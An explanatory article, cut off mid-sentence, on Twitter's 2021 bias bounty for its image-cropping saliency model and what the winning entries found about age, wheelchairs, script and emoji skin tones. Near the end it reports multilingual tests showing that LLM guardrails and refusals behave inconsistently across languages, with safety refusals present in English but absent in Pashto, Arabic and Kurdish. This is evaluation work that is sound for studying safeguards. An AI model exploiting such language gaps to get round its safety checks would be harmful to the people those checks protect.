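# What the other prize winners found in Twitter's 2021 algorithmic bias bounty

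## The cropping model, the contest and its prizes

Twitter, now called X, ran its algorithmic bias bounty challenge for one week in the summer of 2021. A bias bounty is a contest or programme that pays outsiders for showing that an AI system treats groups of people unfairly. The idea comes from computer security, where companies pay "bug bounties" to hackers who report flaws in their software. Twitter's contest dealt with the machine-learning model that had chosen, from 2018 on, which part of a photo appeared in timeline previews. Five entries won money. First prize went to a study of faces, and the other four entries concerned elderly and disabled people, Arabic and Latin script in memes, the skin tones of emoji, and padding added around an image to get past the cropping.

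### From eye movements to a crop

Until 2018, Twitter's software cropped pictures around the most prominent face, or kept the middle if it found no faces, as Lopez (2024) recounts in *Power and Resistance in the Twitter Bias Discourse*. The company then switched to a saliency model, which is trained on records of where people look and predicts which parts of an image will attract attention.

The records came from three public research datasets. For one, according to Lopez, researchers tracked the eyes of 120 observers over 4,000 images, with 24 observers per image. For another, 15 people looked at 1,003 images. The makers of the third used an ordinary computer mouse instead of an eye tracker. The observers were mostly young, and many were undergraduates. Twitter may also have used other data, since *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* (Birhane, Prabhu and Whaley, 2022) points to an older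 Twitter blog post that also mentions "some third-party saliency data". Twitter based the model on DeepGaze II, a research network that starts from features learned in object recognition, and made it smaller so that it could run on every upload.

Twitter's own researchers published the procedure. As Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) describe it in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, it ran like this:

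1. The software lays a grid of points over the image, and the model gives each point a saliency score. A higher score means a stronger predicted pull on the eye.
2. The software finds the single highest-scoring point, the crop point.
3. If the scores on the left and right of the image nearly mirror each other, the software ignores the crop point and crops around the centre.
4. Otherwise it trims either the width or the height until the picture has the shape that the device needs, keeping the crop point inside the frame.

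The model tended to give high scores to people, objects, text and areas of strong contrast, although nobody had written those categories into the code. Lopez stresses that the model reproduces viewing patterns and has no concept of a person, let alone of race or gender.

Twitter's code chose the crop point by argmax, meaning that it took the position with the highest score and discarded the other scores, however close they were. A small average difference in scores can therefore decide nearly every crop, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that faces from group A have a top score of 0.82 on average and faces from group B 0.80, and that someone makes 1,000 images with one face from each group. If scores hardly vary from photo to photo, with a standard deviation of 0.005, group A's face has the higher score in about 998 of the images. A rule that picked a face at random, in proportion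 to its score, would have split the same images about 506 to 494.

The number of wins depends heavily on how steady the gap is. With the same averages, group A wins about 760 times if the standard deviation is 0.02, but only about 556 times if it is 0.1. (All these figures assume bell-shaped scores that vary independently.) A lopsided count is therefore good evidence that one side scores higher consistently, but not that it scores much higher.

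Yee and colleagues found that the scores of different people in one photo usually differ only slightly. They add that everyone who uploads the same photo gets the same crop, so when a photo is widely shared, a slight difference in scores decides who is shown in the crop across the whole service.

### The complaints and Twitter's own study

In September 2020, users began posting test pictures that seemed to show the preview favoring lighter-skinned people. One picture paired Barack Obama with the Republican senator Mitch McConnell to see whose face the preview would show. Twitter replied in October with *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*. It wrote that its tests, which compared each pair of demographic groups 200 times, had not shown racial or gender bias, but it conceded that automatic cropping could do harm and promised a more rigorous analysis.

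That analysis appeared in May 2021 and reversed the earlier finding. Yee and colleagues collected photos of celebrities through Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, and ran a paired test: a test that puts two items in one image and records which of them the crop point falls on. They sorted the photos into Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and drew 10,000 random pairs for each of the six possible match-ups. A company post, Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), gives the results as distances from an even split:

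| Comparison | Favoured side | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 8% |
| White and Black people | White people | 4% |
| White and Black women | White women | 7% |
| White and Black men | White men | 2% |

A distance of 8% means that the crop point fell on the woman in about 58 of every 100 pairs. The widest gap was between white women and Black men, at 63.5% to 36.5%. With 10,000 pairs, the sampling error is about one percentage point either way, so even the smallest of these differences is unlikely to be due to chance.

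The cause is less clear. When the researchers scored each photo on its own and compared the scores afterwards, the preference for white men over Black men reversed and the one for white women shrank, while the preference for women over men remained. Most of the photos had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. In an informal test by a Twitter user, with faces on plain white backgrounds, the model had favoured Black faces. Yee and colleagues suggest contrast as a possible explanation, but they call it speculative and add that it would not excuse the disparity. In any paired test, an item's score can change with what is beside or behind it.

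Birhane and colleagues later repeated the comparison with standardised portraits, in which lighting, expression and clothing vary much less. According to Lopez, they too found race and gender biases in Twitter's model, but also found that a trivial change to the images' lighting, background or proportions could transform the results.

Users had also complained that previews cut to women's bodies. Yee and colleagues found little evidence of this. In 100 photos of each gender, no more than three crops missed the head, and those landed on things such as jersey numbers and badges. They still argued that equal rates would not make the model harmless. They were worried about representational harm, which comes from how a group is shown or left out, rather than from denying it money, work or services. Cropping one of two people out of a photo means something different if the picture shows software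 engineers than if it shows criminals, and a saliency model cannot distinguish between those contexts.

Twitter concluded that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people". In March 2021 it began testing full display of photos with standard aspect ratios, and by May it had extended this to everyone using its iPhone and Android apps. Most automatic cropping had therefore ended before the contest began.

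### The contest

Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, had the idea for the contest three years earlier at DEF CON, a large annual hacking conference. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021) reports that her team had about four weeks to plan and run it. Anyone with an account at HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, could enter from 30 July to 6 August 2021 (Twitter, 2021). Twitter gave entrants the saliency model and the code that turns a crop point into a crop. The judges were Ariel Herbert-Voss, Matt Mitchell, Peiter "Mudge" Zatko and Patrick Hall.

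The fullest account of the rules is in Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, a survey that found five such programmes, all in the United States. Each entrant sent in a written case for the harm, with a suggested score, and a link to code and data with which the judges could reproduce it. The prizes came to $7,000:

| Prize | Amount | Winner | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
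| First | $3,500 | Bogdan Kulynych | Faces |
| Second | $1,000 | HALT AI, a company | Elderly and disabled people |
| Third | $500 | Roya Pakzad | Arabic and Latin script in memes |
| Most Innovative | $1,000 | Vincenzo di Cicco | Skin tones of emoji |
| Most Generalizable | $1,000 | An anonymous entrant | Padding around an image to get past the cropping |

Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss technical university EPFL, used an image generator to alter artificial portraits slightly, looking for changes that raised the model's highest saliency score. He judged the resulting faces by eye and found that the score often rose as a face looked younger, slimmer, more stereotypically feminine, and lighter or warmer in skin tone.

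### How the judges scored an entry

Scoring started from base points for the type of harm. Unintentional harm, which arises from natural images, earned more points than intentional harm, which someone causes by doctoring an image. In both categories, denigration, stereotyping and under-representation earned more than damage to reputation, mental wellbeing or income.

The judges then applied multipliers. An entry scored higher if the harm was severe or if the entrant had measured it along several lines of identity, such as race and age together, and higher still if it affected many users. The judges also considered how likely the harm was to occur if it was unintentional, and how little skill and effort an attacker would need if it was intentional. The remaining multipliers rewarded a well-argued case for why the harm mattered, a conclusive demonstration, and creativity.

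An entry about doctored images, such as the anonymous one, started with fewer points than an entry about ordinary photos. Because several multipliers measured the quality of the submission, the order of the prizes does not rank the harms by size.

### Twitter's reading of the results

Kyra Yee and Irene Font Peradejordi, both of Chowdhury's team, reported the results that September in Twitter's *Sharing Learnings From the First Algorithmic Bias Bounty Challenge* (2021). They took the entries as proof that the company could not find such problems alone. Hi-Network's *Twitter algorithmic bias bounty challenge unveils age, language and skin tone issues*, a copy of an article from the news site ZDNet, quotes their explanation that the biases seemed to be in the saliency model itself and that the model had often learned them from its training data. They warned that other companies' products could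 carry the same biases because the eye-tracking datasets are open.

The explanation is plausible, given how few people supplied the data and how young most of them were, but it remains an inference. Entrants worked with a finished model and could not tell from its scores where a preference came from. The features that Twitter took from object recognition could also contribute, as could simple contrast. A direct test would be to train the same network on gaze data from different observers and compare the resulting models. Yee and colleagues said in their May paper that they had not studied whether the gaze records played a part.

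Twitter did not plan to repair the model. A spokesperson told ZDNet that the company had not held the contest to find further fixes for its service, but wanted to gather people who look for such harms, reward them and learn from them. The spokesperson also said that Twitter had mostly eliminated the saliency algorithm from its service, and Kucenko and colleagues likewise describe the tool as partially decommissioned. They add that neither Twitter nor X has held another public bias bounty.

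### What critics said

The Algorithmic Justice League, an American group that campaigns against harmful AI, examined the contest in *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?* (Kenway, François and colleagues, 2022). Kenway and colleagues saw "potentially wide-reaching value" in the contest, as Kucenko and colleagues quote them, but objected that Twitter never published the winners' scores. Without the scores, outsiders cannot see how the judges applied the rubric, and other organisations will find the rubric harder to adopt. Chowdhury had pointed out in a Marketplace interview, *Twitter wants bounty hunters to help fix its image cropping algorithm*, that the rubric itself was public. This partly answers the objection, because anyone can score an entry again, but they cannot compare the result with the judges' scores.

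Their more basic objection to the weighting is that a multiplier for the number of people affected discourages entrants from studying harms to small groups, such as trans people. Severity counted as well, and second prize went to an entry about elderly and disabled people, but a list of winners doesn't show which studies people decided not to attempt. The report also faulted Twitter for paying nothing to the users who had raised the problem in 2020. Sasha Costanza-Chock, one of the report's authors, still called the opening of the algorithm a step forward, but insisted that companies also need internal teams for bias and harm, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Behind the scenes* (2021).

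Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that monitors automated decision-making, praised the experiment but thought the target "relatively unimportant". He is largely right, because the algorithms that order the timeline and choose which advertisements people see matter far more, and those stayed closed. The Algorithmic Justice League made the related point that Twitter ran little risk with a model whose flaws were already public. But Birhane and colleagues also audited cropping tools from Google and Apple, so findings about this kind of model apply beyond one retired feature. Twitter also said that Chowdhury's team was studying bias in its recommendation models, though it did not open those to outsiders.

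Kayser-Bril also called the prizes modest, since $7,000 for five winners left about 25 participants with nothing. The later programmes in the 2025 survey that announced a fixed sum paid more, up to the $24,000 that the US Department of Defense offered in 2024. Their contests also ran for six weeks to two months, compared with one week for Twitter's. The short deadline may have hurt the contest more than the small prizes did. Kulynych says in *Could bug bounties help find biased algorithms?* that future entrants would need longer to prepare a good submission, and the other four winners had the same deadline.

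Lopez argues that entrants gained no real insight into the model's inner workings, although they could feed in images and get back a map of saliency scores, the highest score and the resulting crops. In her view, this let Twitter claim transparency while it drew on the unpaid work of most participants and strengthened its own standing in the debate about bias. Kucenko and colleagues, by contrast, class the contest as "open box", because Twitter gave entrants more access than an ordinary user had. The two descriptions are compatible. Running the model on any image is enough for a paired test to show that the crop point favours one group, but it helps much less in explaining why.

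## HALT AI: people with white hair and people in wheelchairs

HALT AI won second prize for an entry about people with white or grey hair and people who use wheelchairs. The hair result comes from a simple experiment and is fairly easy to interpret. The wheelchair result is harder to interpret because a person in a wheelchair also sits lower in the picture than the people standing nearby. Published accounts differ on whether HALT AI found the wheelchair result.

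### Who entered

HALT AI was still a University of Toronto project at the time of the contest, although Kucenko and colleagues call it a company and several press reports from August 2021 call it a startup. Tierney (2021), in *New U of T initiative to assess bias in AI systems*, reported that June that Parham Aarabi, an engineering professor, led it. It grew out of conversations among AI researchers early that year, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researcher launches group to help detect hidden biases*, and in May it began testing other organisations' AI systems for free. Its members included heads of diversity at large companies and specialists from University College London and Stanford. Four days before the contest opened, CityNews' *U of T team working to address biases in artificial intelligence systems* (2021) described it as a university team, which had by then worked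 on 20 AI systems.

A few months later, in late 2021, HALT AI left the university and became a company, with Amanda Cosco and Roya Sedigh as co-founders and Aarabi as an adviser, according to the Canadian technology news site BetaKit. By then it had a different product, a dashboard that measures the diversity of the people in a brand's social media pictures. Cosco and Sedigh came from ModiFace, a firm Aarabi ran that makes software for trying on make-up digitally. Editing a person's looks in a photo was therefore familiar work for Aarabi, though no account identifies the software used for the contest entry.

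### The hair test

HALT AI took photos with several faces, artificially lightened people's hair and recorded whom the model picked. According to Wagner's *Hackathon Points to More Biases in Twitter Algorithm*, which draws on an NBC News report, the lighter the hair, the less often the model picked that person. Twitter said in its September summary, as relayed by Hi-Network, that the model "almost never" chose people with white hair as the most salient person in such a photo.

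Changing only the hair is a better design than comparing photos of different people, because the face and its place in the frame stay the same. Older people in ordinary pictures may differ from younger ones in clothes, posture and where they stand, and any of these could change a saliency score. The steady decline at each step of lightening is also less likely to be a fluke than a single before-and-after difference.

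Neither Twitter's award post nor the press reports give the number of photos HALT AI used, the number of faces in each one or how far the selection rate fell. The judges must have seen more, because the rules asked every entrant to describe quantitative and qualitative methods. But the prize is weak evidence of the size of the effect, because Twitter's team had less than 48 hours to read and grade all the entries, according to Tech Brew.

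The meaning of "almost never" depends on both missing counts. If everyone in a photo of five people has the same chance of being picked, each person will be passed over 80% of the time. Across ten such photos, each with one white-haired person, the model would by chance pick none of the white-haired people about 11% of the time. Across fifty such photos, the probability is about one in 70,000.

The size of the score difference implied by the result also depends on the number of faces. Only the highest score counted, so a face had to outscore every other face in the photo. Suppose that lightening someone's hair lowers their score by one standard deviation, and that scores are again bell-shaped and independent. In a photo of two people, that person would still have the highest score about 24% of the time, compared with 50% before. In a photo of five, they would have it about 5% of the time,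 compared with 20%. A moderate reduction in scores for white hair could therefore look like near-total exclusion in group photos.

The test lightened the hair without adding wrinkles or changing the shape of the face, so it shows a preference against light hair, not necessarily against old age. If the effect is real, it should also hurt young people with bleached hair and spare old people who dye theirs dark. Most people with white hair are old, though, so older people would bear most of the harm. The first-prize entry found that younger-looking faces often scored higher, which makes a broader age preference more plausible.

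Contrast could also affect the score, though the direction would depend on the picture. White hair stands out against a dark wall and fades into a bright sky. Lightening the hair also weakens the edge between hair and face on a light-skinned person and strengthens it on a dark-skinned one. If the model simply gave higher scores to higher contrast, lightening would lower the score in some of these cases and raise it in others. Repeating the test with several backgrounds and skin tones would show whether this happens. Darkening the hair by the same amount would also be a useful check. If that lowered the score too, the model might be responding to traces of the editing.

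### Wheelchairs and height in the frame

*Twitter Pays User $3,500 For Showing Its AI Favors Slimmer People* (Leow, 2021) reproduces the award post, in which Twitter praised HALT AI for showing that the algorithm cropped out elderly and disabled people and reinforced "spatial gaze biases", meaning people's habit of looking at some parts of a picture more than others. If the model has learned this habit, its crops hide the parts that people already tended to overlook.

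The Register's *Twitter's AI image-crop algo is biased towards people who look younger* describes the finding most clearly. It reports that the tool was more likely to crop out people in wheelchairs, who sat lower in the photo, than people standing upright. Other reports don't mention height. The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) says only that the algorithm "sometimes crops out" people using wheelchairs. Robitzki, in *Twitter’s Image-Cropping Algorithm Was Shockingly Racist, Ableist, Ageist*, writes that it would crop out the wheelchairs themselves. That is a different claim, because a preview can cut out the wheelchair and still show the person's face.

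These reports run together three claims that need different evidence.

The model may give lower scores to positions low in the frame. This would affect anyone whose head is lower than other people's, including children and the front row of a team photo. This explanation is plausible, but it does not follow from what researchers know about gaze. People in eye-tracking experiments tend to look near the middle of a picture. In a full-length photo, a standing person's head is near the top and a seated person's head is closer to the middle, so a preference for the middle would help the person in the wheelchair. It would hurt them only in tighter shots, where the seated head is near the bottom edge. HALT AI's result therefore depends on how its photos were framed, or the model favoured the upper part of the image for some other reason.

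The model may give a person a lower score because of the wheelchair, for instance if it learned from viewers who looked away. Or the wheelchair could attract the crop point, as jersey numbers sometimes did in Twitter's own study, and the preview might then show the chair and cut off the person's face.

**Disabled people disappear from previews more often.** This claim is about the outcome, and it could be true even if the model had no preference about height or wheelchairs. Say a photo shows four people standing and one sitting in a wheelchair, and is so tall that the preview can show the standing heads or the seated one, but not both. If the crop point falls on each of the five equally often, the preview shows the standing heads 80% of the time and the seated head 20%. The gap arises because each standing person also appears when the model picks any of the other three, while nobody else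 is at the seated person's height.

The evidence about disabled people is narrow. Many disabled people do not use a wheelchair, and none of the reports mentions a test with white canes, artificial limbs or any other visible sign of disability. "People in wheelchairs, photographed beside people who are standing" would be more accurate than Twitter's "disabled".

### A test that would separate height from wheelchairs

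Swapping the heights would separate the first two claims. Users had tried something similar in 2020. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) recounts that Colin Madland, the PhD student whose post set off the complaints, saw the preview favour his own face over a Black colleague's even after he changed the order of the pictures. Others made test images with Obama above McConnell and then the reverse. If the preview shows the same man in both arrangements, position cannot be the reason.

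For wheelchairs, an experimenter could photograph the same two people several times and vary only the seating and the height. A low platform would raise the wheelchair user without any digital editing. Pictures with an ordinary chair would show whether sitting down is enough to lose the crop. The two explanations predict different winners:

| Arrangement | If only height matters | If only the wheelchair matters |
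|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user's head lower | Standing person | Standing person |
| Heads level | Even split | Standing person |
| Wheelchair user's head higher | Wheelchair user | Standing person |
| Person on an ordinary chair, head lower | Standing person | Even split |

The ordinary photo, in the top row, cannot separate the explanations. The table assumes that the model is biased toward higher heads and against wheelchairs, as the reports suggest. A mixture of the two effects would give results in between, so the experiment would need many pairs of people. With 400 pairs, the sampling error would be about five percentage points either way. The two people in each pair should also swap places and roles, so that a more striking face does not decide the result.

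The experimenter should record whose face remains in the preview as well as where the crop point falls. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* used a similar measure for race and gender, counting how often each face in a grid of three remained after cropping. That count would test the third claim directly, including cases where a person is cropped out only because everyone else is standing.

The right repair would have depended on the cause. Rich Harang, a machine-learning researcher who volunteered for the group that hosted the contest at DEF CON, told The Register that Twitter now had to work out how to fix what the participants had found. If the model favored the upper part of a picture, an engineer could correct that fairly easily by measuring the average score at each position and subtracting it. If the model had learned to give wheelchairs low scores, the repair would probably require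 new training data. And if the problem came from the shape of the preview, no change to the model's scores would fully remove it. Twitter planned no repair, but in August 2021 its code still cropped pictures in links and in posts with more than one photo.

### Who found what

Twitter's award post credits HALT AI with findings about elderly and disabled people. Most press reports do the same, but those that draw on NBC News or Twitter's later summary divide the findings differently. The Hill's *Researchers: Racist Twitter image-cropping algorithm ageist, ableist, Islamophobic* instead credits HALT AI with all the findings, including one about Muslims.

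| Account | Credited to HALT AI | Credited to other entries |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's award post, in Leow | Elderly and disabled people | |
| The Register | White or grey hair; wheelchairs | |
| The Next Web | Grey hair; dark skin; wheelchairs | |
| The Hill | Older people; disabled people; Muslims | |
| Wagner, from NBC News | White or grey hair | Wheelchairs; head coverings |
| Hi-Network, from Twitter's summary | White hair | Elderly and disabled people; religious groups; veterans |

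Twitter's award post deserves the most weight on the wheelchair finding, because Twitter ran the contest and had the entries. The post mentions HALT AI and disabled people together, and the phrase about spatial biases matches The Register's description of people sitting lower in the photo. Wagner was retelling another outlet's story and could easily have credited the finding to the wrong team. Robitzki, who relied on the same NBC News report, credits only "various teams".

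Both versions may still be partly right. Twitter received about 32 entries, according to Tech Brew's account of the final night. Twitter's September summary says that submissions other than the prize winners dealt with disability, and two teams could easily have tested wheelchairs in the same week. The judging also produced a last-minute list of honourable mentions for entries that scored too low for a prize but contained important findings.

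The head-covering result probably belongs to one of those other entries. Neither Twitter's post about HALT AI nor The Register mentions it, and The Hill's short item seems to have combined several findings into one. According to Wagner, the entry found that the model had learned to crop out people wearing head coverings such as the hijab, but he does not name the entrant or describe the test. The word "Islamophobic" in NBC News's headline appears to rest on this result, so that claim has the weakest documentation of those that reached the headlines.

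The headscarf result may also be related to the hair result. A headscarf hides the hair, and if dark hair around a face helps raise the model's score, covering it and whitening it could lower the score for the same reason. This is speculation, but anyone with the model could test it by putting scarves of different colours, and then hats, on the same faces. If a white scarf greatly lowered the score of a light-skinned face but a black one did not lower it at all, the model would be responding to brightness around the face. If scarves of every colour lowered the score and hats did not, the case for a bias against the hijab itself would be much stronger.

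## Roya Pakzad: Arabic and Latin script in memes

Roya Pakzad won the $500 third prize for finding that the saliency model tended to favour English text over Arabic text in memes. Pakzad has a background in electrical engineering and human rights and founded Taraaz, a non-profit that works on technology and human rights, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Roya Pakzad*. In a larger test, which another programmer wrote up for the same contest, the model also mostly preferred words in Latin script. Neither test establishes the cause, but the larger one suggests that the model was responding to the look of the writing rather than the language.

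### The meme test

According to The Register, Pakzad translated the text of memes from English into Arabic and fed the memes to the model. The crop "regularly" highlighted the English text, according to The Verge's *Twitter's photo-cropping algorithm prefers young, beautiful, and light-skinned faces*. Twitter's announcement, which Leow reproduces, refers to bilingual memes, so each test image apparently contained both languages. Hi-Network's description is vaguer. It says Pakzad compared English memes with Arabic-script memes, which could also mean separate images. Separate images would be weaker evidence, because an item's score can change with what is beside it.

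Translating the caption is a sensible design because the picture and the joke stay the same, so a difference in the model's output cannot come from the subject. But a translation rarely has the same length as the original, and it may need a different font.

Neither Twitter's announcement nor the press coverage specifies how many memes Pakzad used, how often the algorithm favoured the English text, where the captions were placed or whether she swapped their positions. These details may be in her own account, "Twitter's Bias Bounty: Gazing at the Mother Tongue", published in her newsletter, *Humane AI*, on 10 August 2021. They may also be in the code of the winning entries, which Twitter released, according to Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people*.

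The order of the captions matters most. If the English text was always on top, a model that favoured the upper part of an image would produce the same result even if the script had no effect. Yee and colleagues ran a similar check with their portraits. They stacked two photos instead of placing them side by side, looked at several of the saliency maps and found negligible differences. This is mildly reassuring, but the check used faces, and they did not report whether the model selected the upper photo more often than the lower one.

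### What the preview hides

Twitter summarized Pakzad's argument as a concern about harm to linguistic diversity online. A preview that shows only one of two languages hides part of the message. If previews keep showing the same language, the other becomes less visible across the service, even though people post in it just as often.

A single reader loses little, since anyone can open the full picture. But someone who reads only Arabic and sees only English in the preview has no reason to open it. Readers also lose more when the two texts differ in meaning, as in a meme whose joke depends on the contrast, than when one translates the other.

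Whether the preview drops a caption depends on the meme's layout. Cropping a meme 600 pixels square to a preview 600 pixels wide and 336 high trims only the height. If the captions run along the top and bottom edges, only one can fit, but if they are side by side, both remain wherever the crop point falls. A count of crop points therefore overstates the harm unless the captions are far apart in the direction that the software trims.

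### Language and script

Twitter's description of the result, which contrasts Latin with Arabic script, is more accurate than The Register's interpretation that Twitter favoured English-speaking users over speakers of other languages. The test changed the language and the script together, so it cannot show a preference for English. Spanish, Vietnamese and Swahili also use the Latin script, while Persian, Urdu and Pashto use forms of the Arabic script. The model also cannot understand captions.

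A fairer test would separate language from script. To isolate language, it could compare two languages that share a script, such as English and Spanish or Arabic and Persian. To isolate script, it could compare the same Arabic sentence in Arabic and Latin letters, since language could not explain a higher score for the Latin version. Examples are easy to find because many Arabic speakers type Arabic in Latin letters on their phones.

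Most Arabic text online is in Arabic script, so Arabic speakers are disadvantaged whether the model favours English or gives low scores to the script. The distinction does affect who else is harmed. A bias towards English would also harm Spanish and Vietnamese speakers, while a bias against Arabic script would spare them but harm Persian and Urdu speakers.

### A test with twelve languages

*Language bias in an image cropping algorithm*, by the GitHub user mattjdavis, addressed part of the same topic. The idea came from a remark in Twitter's May study that text is highly salient, and from the many multilingual street and shop signs. The entry included a suggested score, as the contest required, but was not among the winners.

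For the test, mattjdavis took a list of the 1,000 most common English words, dropped the short ones, and ran the remaining 530 through Microsoft's translation service. Of the twelve languages tested, English, Spanish, Vietnamese and Swahili use Latin script, while Arabic, Chinese, Russian, Hindi, Bengali, Korean, Tamil and Telugu each use a different script. Pairing every language with every other gave 66 pairings. For each pairing, a program drew a word from each language, put the two in one image and recorded which word the model chose. It did this 500, 1,000 or 5,000 times, depending on the analysis. Even with 500 repeats, the sampling error for each pairing is only about four percentage points either way.

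The preferences for and against English were "dramatic", but the Tamil words were longer in the images than the Chinese and Arabic ones, and a longer word gives the model more chances to find a high-scoring point. So mattjdavis made a second set of images with nonsense words, adding random characters from each language until the word was at least 175 pixels wide.

The preference for Latin script remained. English still beat most of the other languages, but not Spanish, Vietnamese or Swahili, which also use Latin script, or Tamil, which does not. A bias towards English itself would have shown up against Spanish too, so this is the best available evidence that Pakzad's result concerns script.

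For the statistical test, mattjdavis compared how often Latin script won against other scripts with how often those other scripts won against each other. The difference was significant (t = 2.46, p = 0.016), but this overstates the evidence because the test treats the pairings as independent, even though all four Latin-script languages share one alphabet. The test covered nine scripts, and Latin ranked first or second, with only Tamil doing comparably well. If the model ranked the nine scripts in an arbitrary order, any given script would be in the top two about 22% of the time. The test is convincing evidence that the model favoured Latin letters in these images, but much weaker evidence that it favours Western writing in general. Russian, in Cyrillic, lost to English, as did every Asian script except Tamil.

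Matching the width also left other differences. The English example has 14 letters and the Chinese one has six characters, so they differ in spacing and stroke density. The Tamil, Telugu and Bengali examples begin with marks that normally attach to a consonant, and real words in those scripts never begin with them. mattjdavis does not mention swapping the two sides, and English is on the left in both sample images. If English was always on the left, a preference for that side might have inflated its wins, but it could not explain why English failed to beat Spanish or Tamil.

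The write-up also shows how much a contest score could depend on what an entrant called the harm. By mattjdavis's calculation, the finding earned 93 points when described as "erasure" (the removal of part of a culture from an image) and 124 when described as "ex-nomination" (the treatment of Latin script as the human norm).

### Why Latin letters might win

The crop point lands on captions because the model favors text in general. Twitter's 2018 post on the cropping system, quoted in Bram.us' *Cleverly Cropping Images on Twitter using AI* (2020), listed text, faces and animals among the things people look at most.

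The strength of this pull is clearest in the 2022 audit by Birhane and colleagues. They collected 336 full-length photos of women at events such as the Emmy awards, all taken in front of logo-covered backdrops, and sorted the crops by hand. In 138 of them (41%), the preview centred on the woman's body instead of her face. The rate ranged from 19% to 79% depending on the event. In these photos, the crop point had often landed on a logo behind the woman, such as the Capital One bank logo, and sometimes on an accessory. In other photos it landed on a logo near her head, so the crop looked normal by luck.

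Twitter's own study also used tall pictures but had found very few such crops, so the logos are the most likely reason for the gap. Writing can evidently score higher than a human face. But Birhane and colleagues did not compare scripts. A general tendency to score text highly would help an Arabic caption as much as an English one, so it can't explain why one script scores higher than another.

The gaze data could explain the difference. If most of the people whose eyes the researchers tracked could read only Latin script, they may have lingered on words they understood and skipped the rest, and the model would have learned the same pattern. The training pictures may also have contained hardly any Arabic writing, in which case even viewers who read Arabic could not have trained the model to detect it. The features that Twitter's model took from object recognition might add to the imbalance.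 Yee and colleagues note that ImageNet, a dataset widely used in that field, consists mostly of images from Western and wealthy countries.

The Tamil result counts against all these versions. Few of the viewers are likely to have read Tamil, and it is probably no more common than Arabic in the training pictures, yet it did about as well as English. Unfamiliarity alone is therefore not enough to give a script a low score.

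The remaining possible explanation is the shape of the letters. Meme captions traditionally use heavy white capitals with a black outline. Arabic has no capitals, and its letters are often smaller and thinner at the same nominal font size. If Pakzad's Arabic captions had less contrast or covered less of the picture, the model could have overlooked them for the same reason it overlooks small print in English. Stroke density cannot fully explain the result, though, because Chinese characters are dense and the model still favored English when the widths matched.

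Anyone with the model could test these explanations separately with fairly little work. Turning the English caption upside down keeps its size, weight and contrast but makes the letters unfamiliar. If it still scored higher than the Arabic caption, learned letter shapes would not be needed to explain the result. Gradually enlarging and thickening the Arabic text would measure the gap. If a slightly bolder font reversed the outcome, the bias would be real in practice but small. Birhane and colleagues found that results from these models change easily, so an experimenter should choose the fonts before looking at the scores.

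A difference in letter shapes seems the most likely main cause, though the gaze data may also have contributed. That would not excuse the outcome, because Arabic speakers shouldn't have to choose a bolder font to keep a model from cropping out their text.

### From captions to language models

Pakzad later applied the same method to systems that do process language. In 2025 Taraaz worked with Respond Crisis Translation, a group that provides interpreters and translators to refugees, on an open-source platform for comparing a language model's answers across languages. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* reports 655 evaluations by eight linguists working in Arabic, Persian, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish, all of which use forms of the Arabic script. The linguists gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small questions that asylum seekers might ask, and found the answers less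 accurate and less useful than those in English. One question came from an undocumented person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss who could not see a doctor and wanted herbal remedies. Gemini sometimes refused to list any in English and urged medical care, but it never refused in Pashto, Arabic or Kurdish.

A reader of these memes can lose more than half of the joke. The cause is the language as well as the script, because these models learn from text and have far more of it in English.

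With Daniel Nissani of Mozilla.ai, Pakzad then tested guardrails, programs that check a model's answers against a safety policy. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, they wrote 30 scenarios in English, translated them into Persian and had each answer scored twice, once against an English policy and once against its Persian translation. As with the memes, only the language changed. On a scale from 0 to 4, one guardrail, Glider, gave the same answer scores at least two points apart in 78 of 180 cases. Another, FlowJudge, did so in only three, though Pakzad and Nissani suspect that it was lenient with everything. They ran both only once, so some of Glider's differences may be random. They repeated the test three times with a third guardrail, built on GPT-5-nano, and its verdict still changed with the language of the policy in 10% to 21% of cases, depending on which model had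 written the answers.

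## Vincenzo di Cicco and an anonymous entrant: emoji skin tones and nearly invisible pixels

The last two prizes went to entries about things that people add to a picture. Vincenzo di Cicco tested emoji and found that the model usually preferred lighter skin tones. An anonymous entrant changed the model's choice by adding pixels that a viewer would hardly notice. Di Cicco published the method, the results and a list of weaknesses, but Twitter's award post describes the anonymous entrant's result in one sentence.

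### How an emoji gets into the picture

Di Cicco, whom The Next Web describes as a software engineer, published the entry, *Twitter Crop Emoji Bias*, under the name 0xNaN. Twitter's Android app let people add stickers to a photo before posting it. The stickers came from Twemoji, Twitter's own set of emoji images, which offers many human figures in five skin tones. The cropping model never receives an emoji typed in a post, because it is text, but the app drew stickers into the photo as pixels, so the model would score them along with everything else.

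Di Cicco could see that posted photos had the stickers merged into them, but could not confirm that the model had received the merged version, because Twitter had by then turned off automatic cropping for most posts. The Register noted exceptions for links and multi-photo posts, so a few tests with such posts might have shown which version the model received.

### The experiment

Di Cicco downloaded the Twemoji images that have a specified skin tone, picked random pairs and placed each pair in one picture, one emoji above the other. Di Cicco ran about 50,000 of these pictures through Twitter's code, recorded which emoji the crop point fell on and calculated how often the model preferred each tone, using confidence intervals to judge whether the differences could be due to chance.

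Random pairing could put a light-skinned thumbs-up with a dark-skinned firefighter. That adds noise but shouldn't favour any tone, because the same drawings generally come in all five tones. If the tones were equally common, each combination of two different tones had about 4,000 pictures, giving a sampling error of about ±1.5 percentage points. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because the same drawings recur.

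Light-toned emoji had "+17% probability to be chosen more than the expected baseline", and in general the lighter the emoji, the more often it won. The exception was that dark emoji beat medium ones. Di Cicco's summary does not define the baseline. If each emoji in a pair should win half the time, the figure has two possible meanings:

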